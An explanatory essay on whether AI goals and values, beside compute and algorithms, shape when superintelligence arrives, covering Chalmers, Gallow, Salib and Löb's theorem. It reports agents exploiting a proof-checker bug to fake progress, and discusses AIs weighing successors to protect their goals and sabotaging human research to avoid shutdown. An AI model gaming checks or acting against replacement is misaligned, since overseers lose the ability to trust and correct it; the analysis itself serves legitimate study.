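# Technical progress and built-in values in forecasts of superintelligence

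## What it means for superintelligence to depend on technology or on values

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who forecast when such a system might arrive usually extrapolate technical trends in how much computing power developers buy, how efficiently their algorithms use it, and how much of the research AI systems can do themselves. Another argument is that the goals and values of AI systems also affect when superintelligence arrives, or whether it arrives at all, and that forecasters should consider them alongside technical trends.

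*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes extrapolation as the most widely used statistical forecasting technique and gives an example from chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. They didn't need to ask what a chess program valued, because the programs played no part in improving chess programs and nobody had much reason to stop that work for fear of what a better one would do. Neither point holds so clearly for the AI systems of 2026, so the argument that values matter to a forecast is stronger for them.

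### The basic terms

Some definitions of superintelligence are much more demanding than others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), requires only that AI can do approximately everything better than the reader can. Forecasters who use the lower standard will name an earlier date, even if they expect the same progress in AI as those who use the higher one.

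A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. A single year can at best summarize that distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. A system's goals here are the outcomes it tends to steer towards across many situations, whether or not it feels anything about them. An aligned system can still behave badly, because developers can intend bad things.

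Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how a company hands a share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings the following one sooner still. Some writers use the term only for the extreme case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Genewein and colleagues also count weaker loops, and hold that some are already running. Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun even when they are describing the same laboratory.

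### The capability factors

A capability factor is anything that changes what AI systems are able to do. The main ones are these, with growth rates from Genewein and colleagues:

- Computing power lets developers train larger models on more data, run more copies, and give each copy longer to work on a problem. Better chips have raised the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last ten years.
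- Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation, by about three times a year (some estimates put it at six).
- Data give a model the patterns it learns from, so more and better data widen the range of tasks it can do. Good human-written text may run out later this decade, and developers increasingly have models generate their own.
- Research labour, human or artificial, lets a developer try more ideas. A company needs years to train more human researchers, but could run twenty times as many copies of an artificial one within hours, by taking computers off other work.
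- Coordination lets many copies divide a task and specialise, so that a group can solve problems that defeat any single member.

Multiplying the yearly growth factors for chips (1.5), spending (2.5) and algorithms (3) gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Ten more years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They stress that each rate is uncertain and that nobody knows how effective compute translates into capability. Capability might grow far more slowly than effective compute.

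Values enter the forecast through research labour. While humans do all the research, an AI system's goals can affect when superintelligence arrives only through how humans react to them. Once AI systems do a good part of the research, their goals might also affect its quality, or whether it happens. There is some evidence that this stage has begun. The research organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. It reported that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that 80% from the public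 version, so outsiders can't check much of it.

### Four ways in which values could matter

A value factor is anything about a system's goals and values, or about how people respond to them, that changes when superintelligence arrives or what results from it. There are at least four candidates, and they differ enough to need separate names.

Progress to superintelligence could depend on willingness, since a system's goals could decide whether it works on improving itself or building successors at all. It might be able to design a better system but not do so, because the result would serve none of its goals or because the successor might have different ones. The philosopher David Chalmers calls whatever stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems a "defeater", and unwillingness would be one. How likely an unwilling system is depends largely on two claims.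 The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, including self-improvement. Technical forecasters tend to take willingness for granted. Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, without claiming the list is complete, and unwillingness is not among them.

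Even a willing system can produce research that nobody can trust enough to use. In AI research, a system proposes a change, a test scores it, and the next system inherits whatever scored well. If the system aims for a high score rather than a real improvement, its developers either build on bad results or spend their time checking every result. Either way, its work is worth less than its ability suggests. Genewein and colleagues recount a case study by Paglieri and others in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents reported the cheating and staged a boycott. A forecaster who counted accepted proofs would have recorded progress where there was none. Genewein and colleagues treat the lack of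 tests that keep pace with such systems as a separate bottleneck that could stall self-improvement.

People may also delay development because a system's goals look wrong to them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Because this kind of delay depends on what people believe about a system's goals, a well-aligned system that alarms people can cause it, while a badly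 misaligned one that behaves well under observation may not. People may also slow development for reasons unrelated to a system's goals, such as criminal misuse or job losses, and a slowdown for those reasons is not evidence for the argument about values.

The remaining possibility is that the outcome depends on values. A superintelligence's goals determine what it does, and they can do so without changing when it arrives. Two companies with the same chips and algorithms could build superintelligence at the same time, but the two systems could then act very differently because their goals differ.

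"Progress towards superintelligence depends on values" is therefore a claim about timing if the speaker has willingness, trust or delay in mind, and a claim about outcome otherwise. An engineer who points to a trend line and says that values make no difference and a philosopher who says they make all the difference may both be right, the first about the date and the second about what follows. Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence about one question as evidence about the other. People cite the harm a misaligned superintelligence could do as a reason to expect one later, or the steadiness of computing trends as a reason not to worry. Better alignment should improve the outcome, but it may also bring the date forward, because AI research becomes easier to trust and people have less reason to hold it back.

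### The argument for counting both

Stated as premises, the case about timing runs:

1. The date at which AI reaches superintelligence depends on capability factors.
2. The goals of AI systems, or people's responses to those goals, change how fast the capability factors grow or how much developers can get out of them.
3. The change is large enough to move the timeline noticeably.
4. The technical trends that forecasters extrapolate do not already contain it.
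5. Therefore a forecast of the date should count value factors as well as capability factors.

The argument about outcome is that a superintelligence's actions depend on its goals as well as its abilities, so a forecast of those actions must account for both, regardless of when the superintelligence arrives. This argument does not rely on premises 3 and 4.

Few people would dispute premise 1, and measured trends like those listed above support it. Premise 2 needs different kinds of evidence for willingness, trust and delay. Willingness is so far mostly a subject of philosophical argument, since no existing system has had the chance to decline to build a superintelligence. Experimenters can test trust by giving models research to do and checking the results. The evidence on delay is what companies and governments have done when a system's goals worried them.

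Premise 3 is about size, and assessing it takes a forecasting model, but the growth rates above allow a rough calculation. If worry about misaligned systems led governments to hold spending on hardware flat, while chips and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11.25. A thousandfold increase would then take a little over four and a half years instead of a little under three. That delay of less than two years is small compared with the eighteen years between the 25% and 75% dates on Astral Codex Ten. A delay to 2040 would be large for anyone who expects superintelligence within two or three years.

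Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Developers already routinely train their models to follow instructions, so the trends of recent years reflect whether that training helps or slows progress. Adding a separate penalty for alignment work would count the same effect twice, unless the problem is growing faster than it used to. Evidence for that would be a break in the trend, where progress slows or developers stop because of something they found in a system's goals. Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion by rejecting this one.

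### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A traveller wants to know whether she will reach a meeting by noon. If the railway staff do not strike, her chance is 90%; if they do, it is 10%. Those are conditional forecasts, each stated on the assumption that something else holds. If the chance of a strike is 30%, the unconditional forecast is their weighted average:

P(on time) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

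She could quote 90% or 66% and be right both times, provided she says which one she means.

AI forecasters often leave out the conditions their forecasts depend on. Mowshowitz includes his. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and 2028 still ended without something close to an AI that can take over AI research. He adds that the dates move later if companies or governments limit the pace. Quoting the first remark without its condition would present a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people then checked, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, because an official can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would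 change it.

A forecast that assumes nobody slows down on purpose still depends on more than technology. It also depends on whether AI systems are willing to do the work and can be trusted to do it well, because a system might decline the work or do it badly even when everyone is racing.

### What the timeline is a timeline to

In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* collected three alarming statements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, expected the intelligence explosion (a very fast run of recursive self-improvement) in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow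 the government. These statements don't contradict each other, because the first is about when a process starts, the second is about when AI reaches a level of ability, and the third is about an event in the world.

Technical forecasters usually choose a level of capability as their end point. The AI Futures Project, for instance, forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system may exist inside one company long before anyone outside notices a difference.

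A capability can exist long before it affects the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from the onset of social change, and attribute much of the apparent disagreement about dates to confusing the three. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The gap is hard to predict. Factory productivity in the United States rose two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that the gap between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them will be less than ten years. A system's values can lengthen or shorten the gap even if the date of the capability is fixed, since employers and regulators may hold back a system whose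 goals they doubt.

The last kind of end point is the loss of the ability to change course. Mowshowitz calls it the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference, and thinks it possible though unlikely in 2027. Its date depends on what AI systems can do, how much control people have handed them, and what the systems would do with that control. A misaligned system might bring it about before meeting any strict definition of superintelligence, while an aligned superintelligence might leave people able to change course indefinitely. A system's goals can therefore affect timing as well as outcome, because they can determine when this point comes, or whether it comes at all, without changing the date at which the system reaches a given capability.

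## Arguments about whether an AI would want to improve itself

The idea that an AI would improve itself until it was superintelligent goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

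Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's passage and adds the unstated condition that each machine in turn does what it is capable of. Good's premises cover only what a machine could do, but he concludes that an intelligence explosion would happen. A machine that could design a better successor but didn't would fit his premises and still end the explosion.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

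Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
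4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a forecaster can learn very little about dates from the argument. For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. For premise 2, he argues that engineers can usually extend whatever method produced an AI, for instance by improving its learning algorithm. Brain emulation is an exception, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent.

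Premise 3 is Good's argument stated as a mathematical induction. It assumes that each system can build another that exceeds it in intelligence by at least some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 10% and superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough. The assumption relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

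The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that his argument stipulates gains of a minimum size, so the question is whether the proportionality thesis is true. He was disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper concentrated on that thesis. Selmer Bringsjord argued that a system of one computational class can never create a system of a higher class. Chalmers replies that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within it. Both objections are about capability, and they would apply equally if every system wanted to improve itself.

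### Motivational and situational defeaters

Chalmers assumes that anyone with a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Anything that stops a human or an AI from using its capacity to create intelligent systems is therefore either a motivational defeater (a lack of desire to create them, or a desire not to) or a situational one, such as a war or an energy shortage.

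The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, was unimpressed. Writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way, and complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, and it uses "defeater" more narrowly than Pigliucci did. The argument would fail without any defeater if intelligence had an upper limit near the human level, or if returns diminished too quickly, which Chalmers calls structural obstacles. He also considers correlation obstacles, where one ability, such as programming, grows rapidly without improving the abilities people care about, such as making peace.

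Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. People may decide against building AI+ or pass laws to prevent it. AI+ systems may also decline to create successors, either because their designers made them averse to doing so or because they work out that successors are not in their interest. One reply is that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI+ would be enough to start the explosion. Chalmers agrees if that system comes first. If it comes later, AI+ systems with other goals may already be able to block it. The date of superintelligence could therefore depend on the order in which systems with different goals appear.

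Chalmers proposes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People study these systems, decide whether to go on, and give any next generation the same aversion. Chalmers says this is far from foolproof. Competition may lead developers to drop the constraint, and the value may not survive many generations, since a system facing an emergency might build a powerful successor without time to get its values right. If the approach worked, however, it would delay superintelligence through the systems' values, without restricting chips or algorithms.

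Chalmers's critics mostly left motivation aside. Prinz (2013) mentions it as a possible defeater, but the objection that Chalmers answers is about catastrophe. It holds that we may be living in a simulation, and that its makers would probably destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Chalmers replies that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose their makers little danger. Francis Heylighen came closer to the question of motivation by suggesting that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion, because values need a rich environment to develop in. Chalmers answers that developers can put an AI in a rich environment. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubts that it would arrive in time, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal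 intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent ordinary system first.

### The case that goals hardly affect the pace

A technical forecaster can accept all of this and still leave values out by arguing that almost any goal would motivate an AI to improve itself. Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his 2014 book. Bostrom's version combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. A superintelligence might want only to make paperclips or to calculate digits of π, but it would be more likely to achieve either goal if it survived, kept that goal, gained resources and became more intelligent. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably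 will."

Writers usually cite these two claims as reasons to fear a superintelligence. For a forecaster they do a different job, and orthogonality alone makes the forecast harder. The chance that a capable system improves itself is an average over the goals it might have:

P(improves) = sum over goals g of P(g) × P(improves | g)

Suppose there are only two kinds of goal. Systems with the eager kind always improve themselves, and systems with the reluctant kind do so 10% of the time. The overall share of systems that improve themselves is then 55% if half are eager and 91% if nine in ten are. By the orthogonality thesis, a forecaster can't tell from a system's intelligence which kind of goal it has. She can leave goals out of her forecast only if the probability of self-improvement is close to 1 for nearly every goal, which would be the case if instrumental convergence holds. Capability can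 therefore be forecast without considering values only if both claims hold, or if intelligence determines a system's goals, which orthogonality denies.

### What an agent with random goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He separates the claim that more intelligence would be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational, and only the second predicts the agent's behaviour. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. An agent that wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to upgrade itself first, because the upgrade would delay the milk.

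Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He represents them as a function D that gives every possible world W a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. To sample her desires at random, he assumes that every world has the same expected score, that its possible scores are symmetric around that value, and that one world's score carries no information about another's. Sia picks the act A with the highest expected utility:

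EU(A) = sum over worlds W of D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability Sia gives to W on the supposition that she does A. Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts. If Sia's only options were to upgrade herself or stay as she is, her desires would be as likely to favour one as the other.

When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose some acts than others. If the scores are also normally distributed with a common spread, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. For an act certain to lead to one world, that square root is 1. For an act that could lead equally to any of four worlds, it is √(4 × 1/16), or 0.5. An act with a wider spread is more often the best of several, and also more often the worst, so Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less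 to chance. The difference can be slight. In an example with three acts, Gallow gives the most predictable a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable 29%. Enhancing her own intelligence seems to leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a smarter Sia would choose, and this gives Gallow some reason to think she is less likely to do it.

He finds two other biases, one of which is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change them, in which case she will certainly take a. Two of the three possible worlds are then open to her only if she keeps her desires. If the scores she gives the three worlds come from the same distribution, the best world is one of those two, and she keeps her desires, two times in three. This bias would count against an upgrade that might alter her goals.

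The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later on. This could favour an upgrade if smarter agents face more choices. Gallow warns against reading the bias as a drive for power or survival. For example, a Sia with randomly chosen desires may well prefer to play Russian roulette if surviving a round lets it choose whether to play again, while the safe option ends the game.

How much this counts against instrumental convergence depends on the assumption that desires are sampled at random. Under Gallow's assumptions, an agent that loves a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to like a world with a million and one. Trained systems are unlikely to be that erratic. Developers reward them for completing tasks, and better tools or faster computers help with many tasks. Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to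 want to perform it than to want something random, but sets the point aside. His result still shows that convergence on self-improvement doesn't follow from rationality alone. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, identifies another gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for a step to "promote" a goal. Forecasters who want to leave values out still need to know something about the goals that training produces.

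### An AI's own alignment problem

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He accepts orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and applies them to the AI's own position. A more capable system with different goals threatens its maker, whether that is a human or another AI. He treats words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system behaves.

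An AI that developers rewarded for making paperclips might consider building a more capable successor and copying its own reward function into it. But if that function credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two would compete for the same metal, and the successor would win.

Salib argues that the AI could not guarantee shared goals by giving its successor the same reward function, or by retraining itself, because training can instil a goal that merely went along with the reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in settings with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, although half were useless. The paperclip AI might likewise have come to value bending metal into shape, while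 its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The first AI would then see the successor as wasting metal, even though the successor does better on the reward function.

The AI would have to find its actual goal among billions of parameters to pass it on, the same problem human researchers face. Exact copies would share its goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy would compete with it. Salib considers faster hardware the least risky option, but the AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory to get it. A mind that ran far faster might also develop new priorities.

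Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion using economic models that assumed an AI could not solve the alignment problem. Salib avoids that assumption by asking in what order an AI would gain the abilities to recognise the risk, improve itself, and align the improved system.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does, according to Salib |
|---|---|
| Recognising the risk comes first | Waits until it can both improve and align |
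| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | Improves at first, then stops until it can align |
| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | Improves without a pause |
| Aligning comes first | Improves as soon as it is able to |

Salib expects AIs to gain easier abilities earlier. Most people can understand the risk, a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So AIs will most likely be able to recognise the risk first, then to improve AI, and then to align it. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human capability, at least if the choice is left to AIs.

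Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, and he cites GPT-4 as a system that could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine-learning research. AI systems have since become much better at that research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the systems' work is speeding up progress. This is evidence against the forecast of a plateau, but weaker evidence against Salib's claim about what an AI would want, because these systems do research on their developers' instructions.

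### A calculation for building a successor

Salib shows that a successor is risky to its maker, but agents take risks when the gain is large enough. An invented example shows how large it has to be. An agent scores outcomes by its own goals. It expects S if it stays as it is, G if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and L if the successor doesn't share them. If p is the chance that the successor does, the agent should build when

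pG + (1 − p)L > S

For G greater than L, that means p must exceed (S − L)/(G − L).

If G is 100, S is 40 and L is 0, meaning that an unfaithful successor achieves nothing the agent cares about, the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. If the chance of a faithful successor is between 0.4 and 0.5, the agent should build one even though it will probably have different goals. The difficulty of alignment therefore does not by itself establish Salib's conclusion. If an unfaithful successor would also destroy what the agent has already achieved, so that L is, for example, −50, the threshold rises to 90/150, or 0.6.

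An agent with little to gain is more cautious. Gallow's milk-fetching agent can already do its job almost perfectly, so S might be 95. Even with L at 0, it would need p above 0.95. Agents with the same intelligence and ability to align a successor can therefore make opposite choices because they want different things.

The successor would also build successors of its own. If each generation has a 0.95 chance of sharing its maker's goals, and lost goals never return, the chance that the tenth generation still has the original goals is 0.95 to the tenth power, or just under 0.6. An agent that requires at least a 0.6 chance of preserving its goals would build a successor if it considered only the next generation, but would wait until it could align successors more reliably if it considered all ten.

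### The Löbian obstacle

A result from mathematical logic poses a problem for an agent that would accept only certainty about its successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes the problem. The LessWrong entry *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. If all the agents reason from the same axioms, one can trust another by proving that the other's conclusions will be true.

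Löb's theorem limits such proofs. Suppose T is a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T can already prove. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by the theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do.

The consequence for an agent comes in four steps:

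1. The agent acts only after proving in T that the act is safe.
2. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It can prove only that the successor will first prove each act safe in T.
4. To conclude that the acts will be safe, it needs the general principle that whatever T proves safe is safe. T cannot prove that principle about itself.

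The agent can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms if T can prove those axioms reliable. If every generation does the same, each must use weaker axioms than its maker. A chain that starts with ten levels of axioms then runs out after ten steps, which makes this method a poor basis for unlimited self-improvement.

The obstacle posed by Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand proof. In the successor calculation, an agent needs certainty (a threshold of 1) only when it has nothing to gain (S equals G), and any other agent can settle for strong evidence. Machine-learning researchers already rely on evidence instead of proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code. The methods it describes favour versions that score well on benchmarks, although these scores are only a rough guide to how well those versions will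 go on improving. Löb's theorem rules out one way of becoming certain about a successor, so it would slow a very cautious agent much more than one that accepts risk.

### Upgrades, rivals and obedience

Salib's argument looks weaker if an AI can modify itself instead of building a replacement. Posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, he answered that the risk is the same either way, because if a modification changed the AI's goals, the modified AI would want to keep the new ones.

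The calculation partly supports him. Suppose a small upgrade would raise the agent's prospects from 40 to 50. If a failed upgrade is worth 0, p must be above 0.8, which is stricter than for a full successor because the gain is so small. If a failure can be undone with little loss, so that L is 35, the threshold falls to one third. By Salib's reasoning, the modified AI would not undo the change itself, so something outside it would have to, such as a separate program that restores a saved copy. Some upgrades, such as faster chips or a quicker way of computing exactly the same answers, would hardly affect goals, so p would be close to 1. Since more computing power and cheaper computation are two of the main capability factors, an AI that refused to retrain itself could still contribute a good deal to progress.

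Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. If they are right, an AI could rationally accept an upgrade that changed what it wanted. Their argument applies less well when the AI builds a separate successor, because the original keeps its goals and would face a more capable rival.

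Competition could lead a reluctant AI to build a more capable system. If a rival is about to build one, staying as it is may be worth only 10 to our agent instead of 40. With L at −50, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. At p = 0.5, building is worth 25, so the agent does best to build if a rival is about to and to hold back otherwise. When every agent faces this choice, it is stable for all of them to build and also for all of them to hold back. Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and that it may be easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

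He thinks AIs might coordinate better than human laboratories, because they could show one another their code or predict what an exact copy would do, and there would be few of them at first. He also imagines them sabotaging human AI research with corrupted data and bugs, since people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. An AI able to do that would delay superintelligence by itself, but it would already be dangerous.

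The most important reply for present systems is that an AI trained to obey doesn't need to want to improve itself. Its developers want a better model and tell it to do the research. The relevant G, S and L are then the developers', and a company may expect a large gain from a change that the AI would consider a threat. Salib concedes in a note that people could use tool-like systems to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. He doesn't count it as self-improvement, because such a system has no model of its own goals. Systems that can discuss their goals and still follow instructions fall somewhere between his tools and his agents.

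Whether an AI built to follow instructions would be willing to improve itself depends on whether it stays obedient as it becomes more capable, which experiments would have to test. Chalmers thought that AI without goals of its own might be a useful first step but would not last, because somebody would eventually build autonomous systems. Until then, the people giving the instructions can also refuse to have the AI improve itself, as some developers temporarily did in 2026.

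### If greater rationality brings better values

The arguments so far treat intelligence and goals as independent. Chalmers traces that assumption to David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion would lead to what Chalmers calls a morality explosion, and a superintelligence would presumably be benign.

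The Kantian view could also imply that superintelligence would arrive either earlier or later. An AI that already held the values rational beings converge on could expect its successor to hold them too, so its p would be close to 1 and Salib's reason for a pause would disappear. An AI with some other goal, such as bending metal, would expect a more rational successor to reject that goal, so its p would be close to 0. Developers would have a similar problem, because later systems might discard the values the developers had tried to instil. Morality might also count against building a superintelligence at all, in which case greater intelligence would itself produce a motivational defeater.

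Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He says that intelligence and rationality may not go together, and that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that includes morality, which a very capable engineer could lack. Intelligence might also shape values without making them moral. Against Hume, he notes that discussions of AI tend to assume that goals are separate from reasoning, but humans may not be built that way and future AIs need not all be.

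Even if Hume was right about which minds are possible, a forecaster can't conclude that capability and values will be independent in the systems developers build. The orthogonality thesis allows almost any combination of the two, but it doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely. The same training produces both a system's abilities and its goals, so a change that makes it better at research can also change what it does with that ability.

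## Experiments on how a system's goals affect its research and its test scores

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers reward particular behaviour, such as following instructions, refusing harmful requests or writing code that passes its tests. Both stages adjust the same network, so training that gives a model better goals, called alignment training, might also increase, reduce or have no effect on its capability. Developers who insist on alignment training will reach any given level of AI later if it makes models less capable, and sooner if it makes them more capable.

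### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" is whatever performance, computing power or labour developers give up to make a system more aligned. OpenAI researchers used the term in 2022 for a drop in performance they found in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. After they rewarded the model for answers that people would rank highly, it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered much of the lost performance by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the new training.

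In the same experiment, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The smaller model was much more likely to do what people asked, though it didn't have more knowledge than the larger one. Alignment training lowered some test scores but made the model more useful, so whether it reduced capability depends on whether a forecaster defines capability as test scores or usefulness.

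Results from August 2026 are similarly mixed for newer models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, freely available models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, then compared each model's abilities before and after the best method.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change after alignment training |
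|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | Flat or higher in eight of ten cases |
| GSM8K | Mathematics problems | Flat or higher in seven of ten, but down 10 points after training against reward hacking |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | Lower in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them |

Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged one of these scores. But each test has only 200 to 300 questions, so their check can miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Each of the ten falls in instruction-following is small enough to be chance, but all ten together probably aren't. If the training had no effect, and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The ten results are not fully independent, because they come from only five original models, and if an original model's first score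 was high by luck, every later version of it would look worse. But even five independent scores would all fall by chance only once in 32 times.

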